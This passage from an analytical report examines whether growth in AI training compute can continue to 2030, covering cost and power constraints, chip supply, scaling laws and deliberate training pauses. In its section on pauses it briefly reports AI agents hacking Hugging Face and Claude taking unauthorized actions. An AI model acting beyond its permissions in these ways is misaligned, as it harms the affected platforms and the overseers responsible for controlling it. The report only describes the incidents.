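That is about 55,000 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run of that month. Between those two models, compute actually doubled about every eight months.

The forecast also depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero's disputed figure. With Epoch AI's later estimate, which gives a doubling time of 5.8 months, the forecast for July 2025 is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 4's total.

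Other extrapolations were too low. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute of the largest models doubled every 9.9 months. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for July 2025, a twentieth of the true figure. Their 5.7-month doubling time for ordinary models gives 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within 20% of the true figure, but a forecaster in 2022 would naturally have used the rate for the largest models.

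In 2018, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that the company expected the fast trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware technology. On that trend, the largest run of mid-2023 would have used about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about a ten-thousandth as much.

Carey doubted Brockman's prediction because of its cost. The compute of the largest experiments was growing tenfold in about a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at $10 million and assumed two spending limits:

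- A company could spend at most $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, and would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of the country's output, as on the Manhattan Project. It would reach that limit in five to six years.

Carey concluded that the trend could last ten years at most, even if new hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper. The calculation mistakenly treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting this changes the range for companies only slightly, to between 3.5 and 4.2 years.

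Carey was right that the trend would end, but it ended before spending reached Carey's limits. Growth slowed almost immediately, when the largest runs still cost millions of dollars. Even Grok 4, at about $500 million, cost a fortieth of Carey's limit for companies. Carey had presented the dates as upper bounds and said the trend could end sooner if AI proved less useful than expected.

Lohn and Musser (2022) updated the cost argument in a Georgetown University policy brief, also called *AI and Compute*. They estimated the cost of the 3.4-month doubling trend at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, and compared it with the costs of famous projects.

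| Date on the trend | Cost of the largest training run |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion, the Apollo programme's yearly cost as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | more than the entire output of the United States |

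Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. The supply of chips set a similar limit. By December 2025, keeping to the trend would have required using every AI chip in every data centre for three years to train one model, and having ten times as many chips would have delayed this limit by only a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

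The 3.4-month doubling trend had indeed broken. They also expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and applications than on larger training runs, but the largest runs then kept growing four- to fivefold a year.

One of their more modest projections held up well. They estimated that training a GPT-4 with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the real model. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's parameter count, so the agreement may be partly luck.

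Cost arguments can rule out a particular growth rate without ruling out slower growth. Applied to the current trend, they put the limit later. If the cost of the largest run rises 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it will reach 1% of US output, about $330 billion, in late 2030, or in late 2032 at the slower rate of 2.4× a year that Cottier and colleagues found. Both dates are based on amortised costs, so a developer that had to buy a whole cluster for the run would reach the limit sooner.

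### Whether the causes of growth can persist

The best reason to expect the causes to persist is that growth has continued as developers found new uses for compute each time an earlier one matured. Lohn and Musser describe how the largest models classified images in the early 2010s, played games in the middle of the decade, and generated text after that.

These changes gave developers new reasons to spend, but not the money to do it. Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending, which started from a very low base. The cost of a single training run rose 2,500-fold between GNMT in 2016 and Grok 4 in 2025. Another increase of that size would bring it to $1.25 trillion, more than the world is investing in AI in 2026.

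Longer training runs, the source of about a third of past growth, will also stop contributing once runs reach their best length.

The supply of new chips is already growing more slowly than it did in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold that year, after ChatGPT's release set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5× a year.

### The case that scaling can continue to 2030

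Several analysts have argued that growth can continue anyway. In March 2024, the Washington think tank CNAS projected that effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, could reach a million times GPT-4's level. It said large technology companies could pay for this themselves, without breakthroughs in chip design.

The most detailed case is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from August 2024. It examines whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year, which would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, similar to the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each constraint on scaling would allow.

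| Constraint | Supply available in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the tightest constraint, followed by chips. To estimate how much power a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need in 2030, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1-405B, whose cluster required 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

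Latency is the delay before one calculation can pass its result to the next. A batch of text goes through a model's layers in order, and each batch has to wait for the one before it, so adding chips does not remove these delays. Epoch AI puts the minimum delay at about 110 microseconds per layer for chips in the same server. A model with 1,000 layers would need 0.11 seconds per batch and could process about 215 million batches in nine months. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is 13 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on that many tokens would take about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower links between servers could raise the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lower the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still far above the 2030 target.

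Some of these estimates now look too cautious. Epoch AI expected the capacity of AI data centres in the United States to grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, or 47% a year. At that rate, capacity would have reached 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. The worldwide total was about 30 GW by then, and in later work Epoch AI assumes that half of AI capacity is in the United States. That gives about 15 GW, more than twice the expected amount.

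The study assumes that the leading company will have a third of American AI capacity and devote up to 80% of it to a single training run. The 80% figure also looks too generous, because Epoch AI's later work divides AI's power use about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the company used only a third of its capacity for the run, the power available in 2030 would fall from 8 GW to just over 3 GW. Faster construction could make up the difference.

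Even if all its assumptions are right, the study doesn't show that training compute can keep growing at its current rate through 2030. Going from Grok 4's training compute to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 takes 400-fold growth, or 3× a year. Growth of 5× a year would lead to 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 17 times the size Epoch AI considered likely to be feasible. That is also above the top of its range for the training runs that power supplies would allow.

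Epoch AI also left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Its researchers later extrapolated the growth of individual AI supercomputers and got a similar result. The leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

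By September 2025 Epoch AI was more confident. Its report *AI in 2030* concluded that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy would likely continue to 2030. The report gave three credible reasons the pace might change: a shift in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up growth.

### The ceiling on developers' share of the world's chips

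In a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You was less optimistic, arguing that compute growth at the leading developers "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share has a limit.

The world's chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were already running. The total had tripled in a year, while OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4× a year. If the two companies start with a combined 20% and both keep up OpenAI's pace, then:

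share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share doubles about every two and a half years and would reach 100% after 5.6 years. The date depends on the difference between the two growth rates.

| Growth of the two developers | Growth of world compute | Share after two years | Share would reach 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 36% | 5.6 years |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 51% | 3.4 years |
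| 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 29% | 8.8 years |

Current chip sales point towards the second row. When sales grow 2.5× a year, the total stock soon grows at nearly the same rate. The two companies would then need the entire stock in 2029. In practice they would reach their limit earlier, because Google, Meta and others will keep many of their own chips.

The figures for individual companies are tentative, as You acknowledges, and two years of growth at two companies is too little to establish a stable trend. Supply could also respond to demand. If the leading developers earn enough, their orders will pay for more factories and data centres, though investment would have to more than double each year to sustain 4× annual growth beyond the ceiling.

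The ceiling applies to a developer's total compute. The developer can keep enlarging its largest training run for some time after that total slows, by taking compute from experiments and customers. If Grok 4 used 200,000 H100s, it occupied just under 2% of the chips sold worldwide by mid-2025. If the computing speed devoted to the largest run grows 3.6× a year and the world's supply grows 2.5×, the run's share would take almost seven years to reach 20%. If runs stop getting longer and the speed has to grow 5× a year instead, it would take about three and a half years.

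Chip production could support the 2030 target if sales kept growing at their present rate. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow 30–100% annually. The main obstacles were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor. If each year's new chips are 44% faster than the last year's, as Epoch AI assumed, the current growth in sales implies that the number of chips made grows about 74% a year, in the upper half of that range. By the end of 2029, total sales would reach about 870 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 2% of that total.

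Buying all those chips would require spending to grow about 1.7× a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $4.7 trillion in 2029, with performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year. Goldman Sachs forecasts spending of 1.4% of world output in 2028, little more than half the amount required that year. On that forecast, sales of computing power would grow about 1.9× a year instead of 2.5×.

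In You's view, progress is unlikely to stop at the ceiling. If spending stayed constant, the world's stock of chips would still grow for years, and new chips would keep improving. Developers could also train new models with the same amount of compute as before.

### Deliberate pauses

Developers could also choose to slow down, and some did in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported that in August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week training pause after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a partial pause at Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

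Anthropic later postponed a whole pretraining run. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of the next model, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is prepared to extend the delay if needed.

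A six-week delay hardly shows up in the compute trend. At 5× annual growth, compute grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate for a closed model. A single delay also doesn't change the later growth rate, but if developers added six weeks to every yearly generation, growth would fall from 5× to about 4.2× a year.

The effect on capabilities may be smaller still. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

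In the same forecasting model, restricting how developers use new AI models would have more effect. Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did so throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These delays are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

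Outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic slowed down because, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, only the company knows the original start date and will know the new one. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and the company's product releases continued. The blogger still believes that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

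The pauses were short, which is good evidence that developers intend to keep scaling. Even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable". Competition explains some of this. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Governments could change that calculation by restricting all competitors at once. Amodei's proposals would let the US government block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement, because a slowdown long enough to make the risks very small would last longer than the American lead over China. The past trend is little help in judging how likely such measures are, because for almost all of that period no government limited the size of training runs.

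### What more compute buys

Training compute could keep growing while models improve less and less. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argues against this worry, saying that more than a decade of evidence supports scaling laws and that they predict an exponential increase in general abilities. The evidence for the laws is strong, but they predict a model's error rather than its general abilities, and each further reduction in error takes a larger increase in compute.

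Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the relationship as:

L ≈ E + K × C^(−κ)

E is again the loss that no model can remove, and K and κ are constants. Only the second term, the excess loss, shrinks with scale, and κ determines how quickly. Lu uses κ = 0.063 as an example, while the corrected Chinchilla fit implies about 0.17.

| | κ = 0.063 | κ = 0.17 |
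|---|---|---|
| Excess loss removed by 5 times the compute | 10% | 24% |
| Compute needed to halve the excess loss | 60,000× | about 60× |
| Time to halve it at 5× a year | 6.8 years | 2.5 years |

With either value, exponential growth in compute removes a constant percentage of the remaining excess loss each year, so the absolute improvement shrinks each year. If compute instead grew by a constant amount each year, the percentage would shrink too.

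Lu concludes that continued scaling requires efficiency to keep doubling, because budgets cannot grow forever. If a developer spends the same resources every year for ten years, with κ at 0.063 and no efficiency gains, the cumulative compute reduces the excess loss by 14%. If efficiency doubles every two years, the reduction is 25%. The conclusion depends on constant spending, though, and until now developers have scaled mostly by spending more.

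A lower loss also doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. A small improvement in predicting text can let a model complete a task it would otherwise fail, or it can make no practical difference. Epoch AI's capability index measures performance on tests more directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more compute adds about 0.065 points to the index, so each additional point takes about 17% more compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute would therefore add about 10.5 points a year, if nothing else changed.

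The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but larger training runs may not have produced most of the gain. The training compute of most leading models grew by at most about 1.6× a year between March 2023 and September 2025, which adds only 3 points a year. Reasoning methods, better data and other efficiency gains would have to account for the rest. If training compute has returned to fivefold growth with the newest models, it now contributes much more, but developers have not published the figures needed to confirm this.

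The index also helps to judge an early claim that scaling had stopped working. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. Progress on the index then continued at more than twice the pace of models without reasoning. That rules out a general stall in capabilities but is consistent with the narrower claim that larger pretraining runs alone had become a poor investment.

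The growth of compute has also been used to argue for pessimism about future progress. The 2019 post *On AI and Compute* attributes this argument to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. If recent progress took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each further increase should be expected to achieve less than people had assumed. The post's reply is that people may have underestimated how capable the systems already were, and that the same increase could matter more as AI approaches human abilities.

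If methods stayed the same, a run at the 2030 target of 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would score about 60 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, equal to a little over four years of progress at the recent rate. This rough estimate extends the relationship between compute and score well beyond any model in the data, and the index does not measure how much those points would be worth to the people paying for the run.
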